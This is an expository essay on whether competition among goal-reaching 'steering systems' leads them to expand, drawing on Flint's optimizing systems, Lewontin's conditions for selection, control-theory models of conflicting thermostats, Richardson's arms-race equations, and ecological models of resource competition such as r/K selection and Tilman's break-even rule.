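# Whether competition among many steering systems makes them expand

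## Steering systems and the argument from competition

A steering system is a physical system that keeps reaching the same small set of outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances. Examples include a thermostat together with its boiler and room, a growing tree, and a crew that builds a house from a blueprint and puts the walls back up when a storm knocks them down. A system can fit this definition without growing. According to an old argument, though, growth still emerges when many such systems compete for the same resources, because those that grow and defend themselves push out the rest.

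### Flint's definition

The description condenses Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an "optimizing system". A system qualifies if it tends to evolve towards a *target set* of configurations from anywhere within a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps that tendency when something perturbs it on the way. Its *robustness* depends on how many kinds of disturbance, and how large, it can absorb and still reach the target set.

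A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a target set consisting of the states in which the room is within a degree or so of 20. Its basin of attraction includes every temperature from which the room can return to those states. If someone opens a window and the air cools, the sensor turns on the boiler, which runs until the room is warm again. An engineer could make the system far more robust by adding a second sensor, a backup battery and a lock on the dial, without changing the target set. The boiler burns more gas in January than in April, but after twenty years it still heats the same room.

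The tree, by contrast, has to grow to reach its target. Flint imagined one in a sealed block of space a hundred metres on each side, with fertile soil and air. The target set is the tree at its full size, and the basin of attraction extends down to a seed in the ground. If someone strips leaves, shifts the soil or even cuts the trunk at its base, the tree grows again. The physics of moving sugars up and down the trunk limits its height. Flint also warned that although natural selection may explain how such a tree came to exist, it does not make this one grow.

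The definition is very broad. Flint acknowledged that it comes close to what mathematicians call an attractor. A metal bar that is hot at one end arguably meets it, because the bar's temperature evens out from any starting distribution. A capped bottle of water does not, because the water stays where it is, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Anyone who wants to pick out intelligent agents can fairly object to this breadth, but it is an advantage for the question of expansion, because the definition doesn't include desires, plans or growth that could settle the question in advance.

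### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument from competition runs as follows.

1. Many steering systems share an environment.
2. They need the same resource, and there is not enough of it for all of them.
3. They differ in how far they grow and in how well they defend what they hold.
4. Those differences persist, or pass from a system to its copies.
5. Systems that grow and defend themselves displace systems that do not.
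6. The population therefore comes to consist of expanding systems.

*Expansion* here means a rise in the amount or share of a contested resource that a system holds, including what its copies and descendants hold. Counting individuals instead can mislead. In *Energy and Evolution* (1976), the biologist Leigh Van Valen imagined two grass seedlings, each spreading by side shoots until it fills a field of its own. The shoots of the first plant stay attached, while those of the second come loose. A geneticist who counts individuals would have to call the second plant vastly fitter, although each plant holds one field.

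The argument is at least a century old. Lotka's *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) made a version of it for energy, and Bettencourt's *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* sets out the steps. Every organism needs available energy from its surroundings. Organisms that harvest more of it sustain larger numbers of their kind and more mass. Natural selection therefore tends to maximize the flow of energy, in Lotka's words "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject". Bettencourt holds that this must be true because it follows from the laws of physics, which seems too strong. Physics guarantees the first step, but the second depends on what an organism gives up to get extra energy and what it then does with that energy. Almost any counterexample could also be explained away as the result of a constraint.

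Van Valen narrowed the claim by proposing that selection maximises *expansive energy*, the energy an organism has left for growth and reproduction after maintenance, waste, the structure of its body and the reserves it guards. He tied this to scarcity with the example of a forest, where light that one plant uses is unavailable to the others, so "what one species or individual gains, the rest lose". He estimated that expansive energy is only about 2 per cent of food energy in both modern humans and a palm. He also listed many other things that biologists thought selection maximised, including efficiency, biomass, stability and the rate of increase in numbers. One of these biologists, Levins, thought the answer depended on circumstances. If he was right, premise 5 cannot be a general law.

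More recently, Joe Carlsmith has applied the argument from competition to value systems rather than organisms. He argues that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" values that maximise growth and power for their own sake.

Premise 5 supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to. Growth and defence are different traits, and if survival depends mostly on defence, the survivors could be well-defended systems that never take anything from a neighbour. The members of a population also cannot all expand once the environment is full. They can all become disposed to expand, while their holdings stay roughly the same and they spend more and more effort competing with each other. This rise in effort is *escalation*, which can happen with or without expansion.

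### When selection occurs

Premises 3 to 5 describe *selection*, a change in the make-up of a population because some variants last longer or leave more copies than others. The most widely cited statement of when it occurs is Richard Lewontin's. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
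- Differences in fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- Heredity: the contribution that parents make to future generations correlates with the contribution that their offspring make.

Lewontin wrote that the population will undergo evolutionary change while the three conditions hold. He did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he allowed that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to whole communities. Dan Hendrycks applied the conditions to AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

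The conditions do not determine which variants are fitter. *Fitness* is a variant's expected rate of survival and copying in a given environment, and a change of environment can erase a large advantage. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA that an enzyme copies. When a chemical hindered copying, a resistant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. So the conditions alone cannot establish premise 5. Establishing it also requires finding out whether growing and defending increase fitness in a particular environment.

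Nor is scarcity among the conditions. Lewontin's example was two strains of bacteria with different division times in more broth than they can use. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, worked through a case of the same kind. Individuals of type A split in two after one day, individuals of type B after two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so a count of offspring per head finds no difference between the types. Their rates of growth do differ. Each type's daily growth factor λ is the solution of

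1 = Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x)

where the sum runs over ages x in days, l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives 1 = 2/λ, hence λ = 2. For B it gives 1 = 2/λ², hence λ = √2, or about 1.41. From equal starting numbers, ten days multiply A by 1,024 and B by 32, and A then makes up 97 per cent of the total. Yet B has lost nothing and is still growing. It takes premise 2, the limited resource, to turn a falling share into displacement.

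Godfrey-Smith also found that Lewontin's 1970 wording is stricter than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, height will increase in the next generation even if tall individuals no longer have more offspring by then. Only the trait has to be inherited. In the argument from competition, that trait is the tendency to grow, which could persist for a while after it stops being useful.

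Reproduction raises a harder problem, since thermostats have no offspring and most firms and states have none in any ordinary sense. Godfrey-Smith considered a population in which nobody reproduces and B individuals die of disease faster than A individuals, so the share of A rises. He largely accepted the view that such culling alone is not evolution by natural selection. The wider definition of selection given above does count it. A human case that Van Valen discussed suggests he would have accepted the wider usage. Thompson had projected that the share of blood-group A alleles in the human species would fall from about 0.21 to 0.205 in about 35 years, purely because some populations were growing faster than others. No group died out and no new one was founded. Thompson considered the change nonselective, but Van Valen called it selection through the expansion of groups that persist.

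*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes an account of selection that requires neither reproduction nor populations. It requires only an entity whose features vary randomly, whose states persist for different lengths of time, and whose rate of variation is low enough that gains are not lost as fast as they arise. Lewontin's conditions are then a special case. Arthur distinguishes this process from mere filtering, which he compares to pouring gravel through finer and finer meshes until only the smallest stones, which were there from the start, reach the bottom. Selection achieves far more when new variation keeps arising and successes are retained. At one guess a second, guessing a 23-letter phrase all at once would take around 10^25 years, while keeping each letter as soon as it is right would reduce the time to about ten minutes.

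The difference matters for premise 6. Filtering alone cannot make a population more expansive than its most expansive founder, but if new variants keep appearing, only the environment limits how expansive the population can become.

### Three routes to growth and a test

Growth among competing systems need not come from selection at all. It can arise by any of these routes:

- *Built-in expansion* is growth that a system's own target set already requires. The tree is an example, and so is a person who works to raise a bank balance, for whom Flint noted there is no upper bound.
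- *Reactive expansion* is growth by which a system protects its target from rivals that it meets or foresees, as when a state that cares only for its present borders seizes a mountain pass because its neighbour is arming.
- *Selected expansion* is growth that becomes common because growing variants displace others, though no system changes its rule, as when the faster-splitting bacteria take over a flask.

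Built-in expansion is the easiest kind to recognise because it happens without rivals, as when Flint's tree grows alone in its sealed block. To distinguish expansion through selection from reactive expansion, one can hold every system's rule fixed, so that each system goes on growing and defending itself as much as it did at the start, whatever its rivals do. A system that would arm on seeing its neighbour arm has to stay at its initial level, though copies may still differ from their originals through chance errors. If the population still shifts towards growth, the cause is selection. If growth appears only when members change their behaviour, it is reactive. The relevant shift is in the mix of variants rather than the total, since a stand of identical trees gets bigger without any selection among them.

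The test can be applied to an imaginary street where a hundred houses share one weak gas main. Every heating controller has the same modest target, a room at 20 degrees. A few of the boilers came with a pump that draws harder on the main, and on cold nights the houses without one go cold. In one version of the street, a controller can order a pump whenever the pressure drops. Each new pump lowers the pressure for the next house and triggers another order, until every house has one. Freezing the controllers' behaviour would stop the spread, so this growth is reactive. In another version, controllers cannot order anything, but householders scrap any system that leaves them cold and buy the model that kept next door warm. The pumps spread again. Freezing the controllers' behaviour would not stop them, because that behaviour was not changing. Although people do the choosing here, Godfrey-Smith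 regards the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to biological theory. The street as a whole may count as a steering system that tends towards pumps, although no controller in it has pumps as its target.

The argument can fail on this street in two ways. If the main is wider, nobody goes cold and a pump gives its owner no advantage. If pumps wear out a boiler in two winters, the systems that have them may be scrapped first and plain boilers may take over. Neither change alters any controller's target or rule.

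The routes can also combine. If only some controllers can order pumps, and householders scrap the controllers that cannot, the growth in pumps is reactive while the ability to react spreads by selection. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to specify which trait they are asking about.

### What the evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Someone who builds a mathematical model sets every rule, and can therefore prove which assumptions yield growth and which of them are necessary, but not that any real population meets them. Biologists can start a culture with known strains, keep conditions constant and measure shares over many generations, which tests premises 3 to 5 about as directly as possible. But their organisms already multiply when they have food, so biologists can watch selection strengthen or weaken that tendency but will rarely see it arise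 among systems that lacked it.

The fixed-rule test is cleanest with programs, because a researcher can copy a program exactly and switch off its learning. But the researcher also designs the world in which the programs compete, and may build the result into it. Firms and states compete for real stakes and have long records, but nobody can rerun their history. Their managers and ministers also watch one another, imitate and plan ahead, which makes it hard to distinguish reactive growth from selected growth. For AI systems outside the laboratory, the premises themselves are disputed, above all whether developers' choices about which systems to keep, copy and modify favour the ones that expand.

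## Models of rivals that react to each other

Suppose two heating controllers share a room, and nobody ever removes, copies or replaces either of them. Selection can't act on them, so if they work harder together than they would alone, the cause must be how they respond to each other.

### Two controllers in one room

One controller has a *set point*, the temperature at which it stops correcting, of 20 degrees. The other has a set point of 24. Both can heat and cool. With both switched off, the room would stay at 15 degrees. Their outputs u₁ and u₂, in degrees of warming (negative for cooling), add to that:

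T = 15 + u₁ + u₂

Both follow the same rule,

u = k(r − T)

where r is the set point and k is the *gain*, the strength of the response to each degree of error. A lone controller with a gain of 10 settles where T = 15 + 10(r − T), which gives T = (15 + 10r)/11. With both running, T = (15 + 10·20 + 10·24)/21, or 21.7 degrees. The table gives the results for several set-ups.

| Set-up | Room | Output, 20-degree controller | Output, 24-degree controller |
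|---|---|---|---|
| 20-degree controller alone, gain 10 | 19.5 | +4.5 | – |
| 24-degree controller alone, gain 10 | 23.2 | – | +8.2 |
| Both, gain 10 | 21.7 | −16.7 | +23.3 |
| Both, gain 100 | 22.0 | −196.5 | +203.5 |
| Gain 10 against gain 100 | 23.6 | −35.6 | +44.1 |

Together, the two controllers miss both set points and work several times as hard as either would alone. When the gains are equal, subtracting one rule from the other gives u₂ − u₁ = k(24 − 20) = 4k. Since one output is negative and the other positive, 4k is also their total effort, which is 40 degrees at a gain of 10 and 400 at a gain of 100. In either case, only about 7 degrees of that warms the room, and the rest cancels out.

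Yet high gain is desirable in a lone controller, because it keeps the controlled quantity closer to its set point despite disturbances. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011) derived the general form of the equation above in *Perceptual Control Theory*, a survey of a school of psychology that treats behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. If the weather turns 5 degrees colder, a lone controller with a gain of 10 lets the room cool by 0.45 degrees, and one with a gain of 100 by only 0.05. Raising the gain from 10 to 100 therefore makes a controller about nine times as steady on its own, but makes its conflict with an equal controller ten times as wasteful.

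William Powers, the founder of that school, had drawn the same conclusion in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) reproduces the passage. Powers defined conflict as an encounter in which two systems try to keep the same quantity at different reference levels, so that one can correct its error only if the other has one. The better the control systems, he wrote, "the more violent and disabling is the result". He was mainly concerned with conflicts inside one person's mind, but he also gave the example of two people who reach opposite sides of a swinging door. Unlike two rocks, they do not simply come to a stop.

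The last row of the table shows how such a conflict could get worse. If the owner of the 24-degree controller raises its gain from 10 to 100, the room moves to 23.6 degrees, close to what that owner wants. The other controller's cooling more than doubles, although its settings haven't changed. Its owner now has the same reason to raise its gain. Once both have done so, the room is back at about 22 degrees and the total effort is ten times its starting level.

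None of this happens if the targets are compatible. Two controllers with a gain of 10 that are both set to 20 degrees supply 2.4 degrees of heating each, about half of what each would supply alone. Targets that differ are still compatible if they overlap. If one controller's target range is 18 to 22 degrees and the other's is 21 to 25, the second does all the heating, the room settles at about 21, and the first stays idle.

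### Integrators and output limits

According to Taylor (2023), in *PPC Vol 3*, the sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated at a meeting in 1993 that two controllers in conflict resist an outside push just as a single controller would. This "virtual" controller has a gain equal to the sum of the two gains and a set point that is the average of theirs, weighted by gain. The two controllers in the room therefore act like one with a gain of 20 and a set point of 22. A 5-degree drop outside now cools the room by only 0.24 degrees, about half as much as it would with a lone controller. An observer who measured only how steady the temperature was would conclude that the room was under excellent control, even though neither controller is aiming for 22 degrees. McClelland called this collective control and developed the idea in later papers, including one in 2004.

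So far, the controllers' combined effort has settled at a fixed level because each output is proportional to the present error. Many real controllers also contain an *integrator*, which keeps changing the output for as long as any error remains. A lone controller of this kind eliminates its error, but two with different set points keep changing their outputs indefinitely. Suppose that each changes its output by one degree per hour for every degree of error, and that they start by sharing the heating equally, at 3.5 degrees each, with the room at 22. The room is 2 degrees too warm for the first controller and 2 degrees too cold for the second, so every hour the first output falls by 2 and the second rises by 2. The room stays at 22 while the combined effort climbs without limit.

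In practice, a machine's output is limited. Taylor reports that in McClelland's demonstration, escalation would continue until one controller reached its maximum output, after which the other would control the variable as though the weaker one were absent. Suppose the 20-degree controller can cool by at most 20 degrees and the 24-degree controller can heat by at most 40. After almost twelve hours, the first reaches its limit, and the second then brings the room up to 24. The weaker controller no longer affects the temperature, but it still cools at full power, so the other has to supply 29 degrees of heating to keep the room at 24, instead of the 9 it would need without a rival.

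Greater capacity helps a side win, but the weather also favors one side. When it is 15 degrees outside, the heating side needs at least 9 degrees more capacity than the cooling side to hold the room at 24. If its advantage is 5 degrees or less, or if the two machines are equally powerful, the room settles at the cooling side's set point of 20. If its advantage is between 5 and 9 degrees, both machines run at full power and the room settles between the two set points.

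Allies can also add capacity. In *Is external control important for internal control?*, Busseniers (2015) reports McClelland's 1994 argument that social power depends on alignment, because when many people pursue the same goal, it is hard for anyone to do something different. Adding a second 24-degree controller to the original room, with all gains at 10 and no integrators, similarly makes it harder for the opponent to keep the room cool. The room warms from 21.7 to 22.4 degrees, and the opponent has to supply 24.2 degrees of cooling instead of 16.7. Each ally supplies 15.8 degrees of heating, down from 23.3 for the single controller. A system that could copy itself would therefore get closer to its target with less output per copy, although systems in this model cannot copy themselves.

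McClelland (2014) used control theory in *Cycles of Conflict* to build an agent-based model of how conflicts develop over time. He offered it as an alternative to the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of escalation, which relies on positive feedback loops but never specifies them mathematically. The room example shows that conflict can escalate without any individual wanting it to. Each controller only corrects errors, and would settle if it were alone in the room. Whether the effort settles or keeps rising depends on the details of how the systems are organised, as Powers and colleagues also noted.

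### Richardson's arms races

The controllers respond to the room and have no information about each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, modelled rivals that respond to each other directly. If x and y are the armaments of two nations, his equations are

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here k and l are reaction rates, which describe how strongly each nation responds to the other's arms. The "fatigue" rates α and β describe how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g and h are constant grievances. As *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, shows, the two nations are in balance at

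x₀ = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl), y₀ = (lg + αh)/(αβ − kl)

and the balance is stable only if αβ > kl.

The condition can be understood as a series of rounds. If one nation adds a unit of arms, the second nation's equilibrium level rises by its reaction rate divided by its fatigue rate. The first nation then responds to that increase in the same way, so each full round multiplies the increase by kl/αβ. The responses die away if this factor is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1.

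If both fatigue rates and both grievances are 1, a nation without a rival settles at an arms level of 1. With two rivals and reaction rates of 0.5, the responses add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, and both nations settle at 2. With rates of 0.9, they settle at 10. With rates of 1.1, there is no stable level. Starting from zero, each nation reaches about 17 after ten units of time and almost 1,500 after fifty. The controllers with integrators raised their output at a steady rate, whereas these nations' arms grow roughly exponentially.

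The runaway doesn't depend on grievances. With reaction rates of 1.1 and no grievances, any arms at all will start it. Even if both nations are content, with g and h at −1, there is an unstable balance at 10. If both start at 12, they will arm without limit, and if both start at 8, they will disarm. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness", meaning it comes from the reaction rates. Later writers on the security dilemma developed this idea.

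If this last example has a floor of zero and a ceiling of, say, 50, there are two stable outcomes, disarmament and full armament. Which one the rivals reach depends on where they start. In *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation*, Pruitt and Nowak (2014) used a smoother version of the same idea, with S-shaped reaction functions that are steep in the middle and flatter at both ends, and set out conditions under which low and high levels of escalation are stable.

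The runaway disappears if each nation reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, rather than to its rival's total. The first equation becomes dx/dt = K(y − x) − αx + g, with a matching change to the second, and the system is stable for all positive values of the constants. With fatigue and grievance both set to 1, each nation settles at 1, as it would without a rival, however strongly the two react. Richardson rejected this version as an adequate description because arms races do occur, but it shows that even intense rivalry over relative position need not escalate. If each nation instead wants to be ahead by a fixed margin, both settle at a higher level. If fatigue is also zero, they climb forever, like the two controllers with integrators, because their targets cannot both be met.

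The number of rivals also affects stability. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that three nations can be unstable together even when every pair of them would be stable. With fatigue and grievance at 1 and reaction rates of 0.6, two nations each settle at an arms level of 2.5. When a third joins, each nation's combined reaction rate to the other two is 1.2, which exceeds fatigue, and all three arms levels grow without limit. If rivals respond to the total held by all the others, adding rivals makes escalation more likely even when each rival's own parameters stay the same.

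### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and assumed that both sides had the same reaction and fatigue rates. Adding the two sides' equations then implies that the yearly growth in total spending should rise in a straight line with total spending. The four countries' defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The four year-on-year changes fell very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year, which puts the rates in the unstable range. The line crosses zero growth at about £195 million, just below the four countries' 1909 total.

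This is weaker evidence than it looks. Four points are few for a line with two free constants, and adding the equations hides who responded to whom. If each alliance had expanded its own forces at a compound rate and ignored the other, the totals could have followed the same line. Smith points out that exponential growth can also come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, or from both countries' responses to a third. He adds that most surveys, including his own with Paul Dunne, find only limited evidence in time series for stable equations of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962, but the relationship seems to have broken down after 1997, around the time both went nuclear.

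Richardson called the equations a description of what people would do if they "did not stop to think". That makes them less useful for forecasting what governments will do, but more useful for studying expansion, because they isolate what reaction alone can produce. No nation in the model dies, multiplies or is replaced by a better-armed successor. If each nation had kept its arms at their starting level whatever the other did, there would have been no race, so the growth is reactive by the fixed-rule test. A similar spiral can come from selection, and Smith contrasts Richardson's model with the evolutionary arms races that the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described in 1979. Those races are between lineages rather than individuals. Foxes become better at catching rabbits over many generations, and rabbits become better at escaping. An observer cannot tell from a rising curve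 alone which of the two processes produced it.

### From escalation to expansion

In these models, robustness combined with incompatible targets is enough for escalation, and integrators or high reaction rates can make the escalation unlimited. These conditions are not enough for expansion. The controllers in the room use more energy as they work against each other, but they don't acquire anything. A controller that follows u = k(r − T) cannot get a bigger boiler, so when it reaches its limit it stays there, however large the error. Richardson's equations have no such limit, but only because they leave out where the arms come from. Economists who use them usually add income as a variable, and Smith notes that exponential growth could in principle end in bankruptcy rather than war.

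The conflict in the room would turn into expansion if more resources produced more output and the system's rule included a step that seeks them. Suppose there is a common stock of 100 degrees' worth of equipment. The 20-degree controller starts with 20 and the 24-degree controller with 40, as before, and both have integrators. Each orders another 10 whenever it has been stuck at its limit for a day. The 20-degree controller loses at first, but after two orders it has 40 and brings the room down to 20 degrees. The 24-degree controller is now stuck, so it orders 10 and takes the room back to 24. The 20-degree controller then orders 10 more, which empties the stock. Each now holds 50, and the room is at 20 degrees. The 24-degree controller is heating the room by 50 degrees while the other cools it by 45, although 5 degrees of heating alone would have kept it at the same temperature.

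Both controllers have expanded, one from 20 to 50 and the other from 40 to 50, though neither set point has changed. The final size of each depends on the stock rather than on its target. If extra equipment had been useless, for example because the wiring could carry no more current, the orders would have continued without affecting the room. If the rule had not included ordering, the contest would have ended on the first day with the 24-degree controller in charge.

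A system flexible enough to seek resources may also be able to disconnect its rival, which might take fewer resources than outbuilding it, or strike a deal with it. Holding the room at 22 degrees would take 7 degrees of heating between the two controllers, compared with 95 degrees of heating and cooling at the end of the race. Whichever side expected to win would have less reason to accept, since it would have to settle for a temperature 2 degrees from its target to reduce the heating and cooling.

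## Models of selection over a shared resource

The two controllers bought more equipment because each kept losing to the other. When every system instead follows a fixed rule whatever its rivals do, growth can spread only if the mix of systems changes.

Suppose 1,000 systems live in a space without limits. Of these, 990 hold their size and 10 grow by 5 per cent a period, either by getting bigger or by making copies. After n periods the growers hold 10 × 1.05ⁿ units against 990. The two totals are equal when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives

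n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

After 200 periods the growers hold about 173,000 units, more than 99 per cent of the total. Even a single grower starting among 999 others would match their combined holdings after about 142 periods.

Like the slower-splitting type in Godfrey-Smith's example, though, the other 990 systems have lost only their share, and no system has displaced another.

### A limited number of places

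Suppose the world has 2,000 places, each place holds one system, and no system ever fails. The growers fill the last empty place after about 95 periods and then stop growing. They hold 1,010 places and the other systems hold 990. If the world has only 1,000 places, all occupied at the start, the 10 growers never gain another place, whether they could grow by 5 per cent a period or by 50.

To get any further, growers have to take occupied places or outlast the systems that hold them. Suppose that in the full world of 1,000 places, each grower sends a copy to a random place once every 20 periods on average. If the copy always evicts a non-grower, the growers go from 1 per cent of the world to half of it in about 92 periods, almost as fast as in open space. If the occupants repel nine attempts in ten, this takes about 920 periods. Imperfect defence only delays the growers' spread, provided that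 failed attempts do not harm the growers that make them. If more than about one failure in nine also destroyed the grower that sent the copy, the growers would decline instead.

Growers can replace non-growers by outlasting them, even against perfect defence. Suppose 1 per cent of all systems wear out each period, and only the growers make copies, which move into the vacated places. The two types are again equal in number after 94 periods, because losing the same share of each type doesn't change their ratio. But this time the non-growers have fallen to about 384, and after 460 periods fewer than ten remain.

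This result depends on which systems wear out and what replaces them. If growth strains the growers so that 6 per cent of them fail each period, their numbers change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 a period, against 0.99 for the others. Their share then falls even when there are plenty of empty places. And if each non-grower installs a copy of itself in its own place before it fails, no place opens up. A system can therefore hold out against growers without growing, but if systems wear out, it has to arrange its own replacement.

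In many populations, newborns of every type compete for the places that deaths leave open. *The nest site lottery* (2013) analyses the case in which newborns get these places purely at random. Selection eventually favours the type with the greatest lifetime reproduction and, among types that tie, the one with the fastest turnover.

A fast type might produce 0.5 newborns per adult each period and lose a quarter of its adults, while a slow type produces 0.3 and loses a tenth. In empty space every newborn finds a place, so the fast type grows by 25 per cent a period and the slow type by 20. But the fast type has only two offspring in an average lifetime, while the slow type has three. When space is full, the fast type therefore needs half of its newborns to find places to replace its losses, and the slow type needs only a third. Once the slow type is common, too few places open up for the fast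 type to survive.

### r- and K-selection

Ecologists once summed up this difference between empty and crowded worlds in two letters from the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the size of a population, r is its growth rate when there is no crowding, and K is the *carrying capacity*, the size at which growth stops. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and r determines nearly everything. When N is close to K, a high r hardly helps. The biologists Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson proposed that selection works differently in the two cases. As *Reconsideration of r/K Selection Theory* summarises the theory, life histories evolve to maximise r where disturbance keeps numbers low, and to maximise K in saturated populations.

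*Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* describes how the idea of r- and K-selection became distorted. In its original meaning, an r-selected population is almost always growing exponentially. No population can do that for long, so crashes interrupt the growth, and the few survivors of each crash start the next burst. A K-selected population is almost always at a steady level. Eric Pianka then attached lists of traits to the two terms. He correctly linked r-selection with small bodies, rapid development and early reproduction, but he wrongly assigned the opposite traits to K-selection. The first set can also evolve in a stable population if mortality is high and crowding affects the survival of the young or the fertility of adults.

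The theory of r- and K-selection dominated thinking about life histories from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and biologists guided by it collected large quantities of field data. *r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey 2002) recounts that opinion had turned completely against it by the early 1980s. The distinction between growth in open space and survival in a crowd still holds. The theory's weak part is K, because it combines how much of a resource the environment supplies, how well a type finds it and how many individuals the type produces from it. A model that separates these three factors gives a different prediction of which type wins.

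### The break-even rule

The ecologist David Tilman wanted a theory of competition that included its causes. Earlier equations, derived from those of Lotka and Vito Volterra, used a number for how much each species harmed each of the others, but did not specify how. In the model in *Resources* (Tilman 1980), species affect one another only by using up what they all need. A *resource* is anything a population consumes that, over some range, makes the population grow faster when there is more of it.

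With a single resource at level R, a common form of the model gives each type a growth rate per head of mR/(h + R) and a loss rate of D. The constant m is the growth rate that the type approaches when the resource is unlimited, and h is the level at which it grows at half that rate. The population breaks even when growth equals loss:

mR/(h + R) = D

Solving for R gives the *break-even resource level*, which ecologists write R*:

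R* = hD/(m − D)

The population grows when the resource is above R*, which draws the resource down, and shrinks when the resource is below R*, which lets it recover. Without competitors, the population settles at a size that keeps the resource at R*. A second type with a lower R* can still grow at that level. As it grows, it draws the resource down towards its own R*, leaving too little to sustain the first type.

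In an example with two types, A has m = 1 and h = 9, and B has m = 0.3 and h = 0.4. When the resource is plentiful, A can grow more than three times as fast as B, but A needs a lot of the resource to grow quickly.

| Resource level | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

At a loss rate of 0.1, A breaks even at a resource level of 1.0 and B at 0.2. If a few Bs enter a settled population of As, they grow at 0.21 and lose 0.1, so they increase by about 11 per cent a period. As their numbers rise, the resource falls from 1.0 towards 0.2. At 0.2, A grows at only 0.02 against the same loss, so its population halves about every nine periods. B displaces A even though A has a far higher maximum growth rate, B never attacks it, and neither type changes its rule.

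The result reverses at a loss rate of 0.29. A breaks even at a resource level of 3.7, while B, which can never grow faster than 0.3, needs 11.6. The switch comes at a loss rate of about 0.27. Heavy losses keep the consumers sparse and the resource plentiful, which favours the type that grows fastest under those conditions. When losses are light, the population grows until very little of the resource is left, and the type that can sustain itself at the lowest resource level wins.

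At the higher loss rate, B can also disappear with or without competition from A. If the resource level without consumers is only 10, B dies out even when alone. If that level is 20, B can survive alone and disappears only when A arrives. *Competition for resources* simulates a similar pair of cases, starting with many of one consumer and a few of another. The rare consumer takes over in both, but it causes the other's decline only when the supply is richer. The two cases could easily look the same in a record of population numbers alone.

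Claessen points out in a set of lecture slides, *Interspecific competition*, that population size does not decide the contest either. Suppose the loss rate is 0.1, an outside source refills the resource towards 10 by a tenth of the shortfall each period, and one unit of the resource makes three As but only one B. Alone, A settles at 27 members and B at about 10. B still wins, and the total population falls by almost two-thirds. B has expanded, because its share of the resource has risen from nothing to everything, but a count of the total population would show only the decline.

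Under this rule, a system with a modest target can survive if it can live on less of the resource than its growing neighbours can. Suppose a third type, C, has a break-even level of 0.1 but stops multiplying whenever it has five members. B draws the resource down to 0.2, where C can more than replace its losses, so C's five members stay. If C's break-even level were 0.5, B would starve it out, even though C takes very little.

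Such a type is in more danger from its own variants. If a copying error removes the limit from one member of C, its descendants multiply until the resource falls to 0.1. B dies out, and the members that still have the limit can only just replace themselves. They cannot recover from any loss that hits them alone, so their numbers tend to fall over time.

The rule assumes steady conditions and a single limiting resource. With two resources, one type may need less nitrogen and another less phosphorus, and Tilman's graphs show when several such types can coexist. Ryabov and Blasius (2011) call the theory a fundamental framework but acknowledge that its experimental support is mixed, even for one resource.

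### Lotka's principle

Lotka claimed that natural selection tends to maximise the flow of energy through living things, but only "so long as there is presented an unutilized residue of matter and available energy". B's victory over A at low loss rates seems to contradict this claim mainly when the condition is left out. Where the supply is limited, Lotka wrote, the advantage goes to the organism that is most economical with the energy it captures. The contest eventually comes down to two equally economical groups, one of them better at reaching new sources, only while some of the supply remains untapped.

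*What did Lotka really say?* adds that Lotka was writing about *exergy*, energy that can do work, rather than energy in general. That fits his emphasis on how organisms use the energy they capture. In his account, an organism gains an advantage by directing available energy into channels that help preserve its species, so burning more fuel for no benefit would give it no advantage.

Lotka wrote that organisms can raise the flow by adding to the total mass of living matter or by making the same mass circulate faster. He illustrated the second way with American farming. In his day, the country's crops supplied about 137 trillion kilocalories a year, enough for 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested two a year instead of one, the same land would feed twice as many people without more crop standing in the fields at any given moment. So a population could double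 its energy use without occupying new land.

Lotka was also careful about the step from selection to evolution, because selection can act only on the types that arise. He thought that, with so many possible organisms, some that increased the flow would probably turn up sooner or later, but he called this an element of uncertainty and did not claim to have proved it.

The break-even rule helps show where the principle applies. With the outside source described earlier, A consumes 0.9 units of the resource a period and B consumes 0.98. B, the winner, captures slightly more because it leaves less behind, and the source refills faster when the resource level is lower. If the source supplied a fixed amount whatever the level, both types would end up consuming the same amount, and replacing one with the other would not change the flow.

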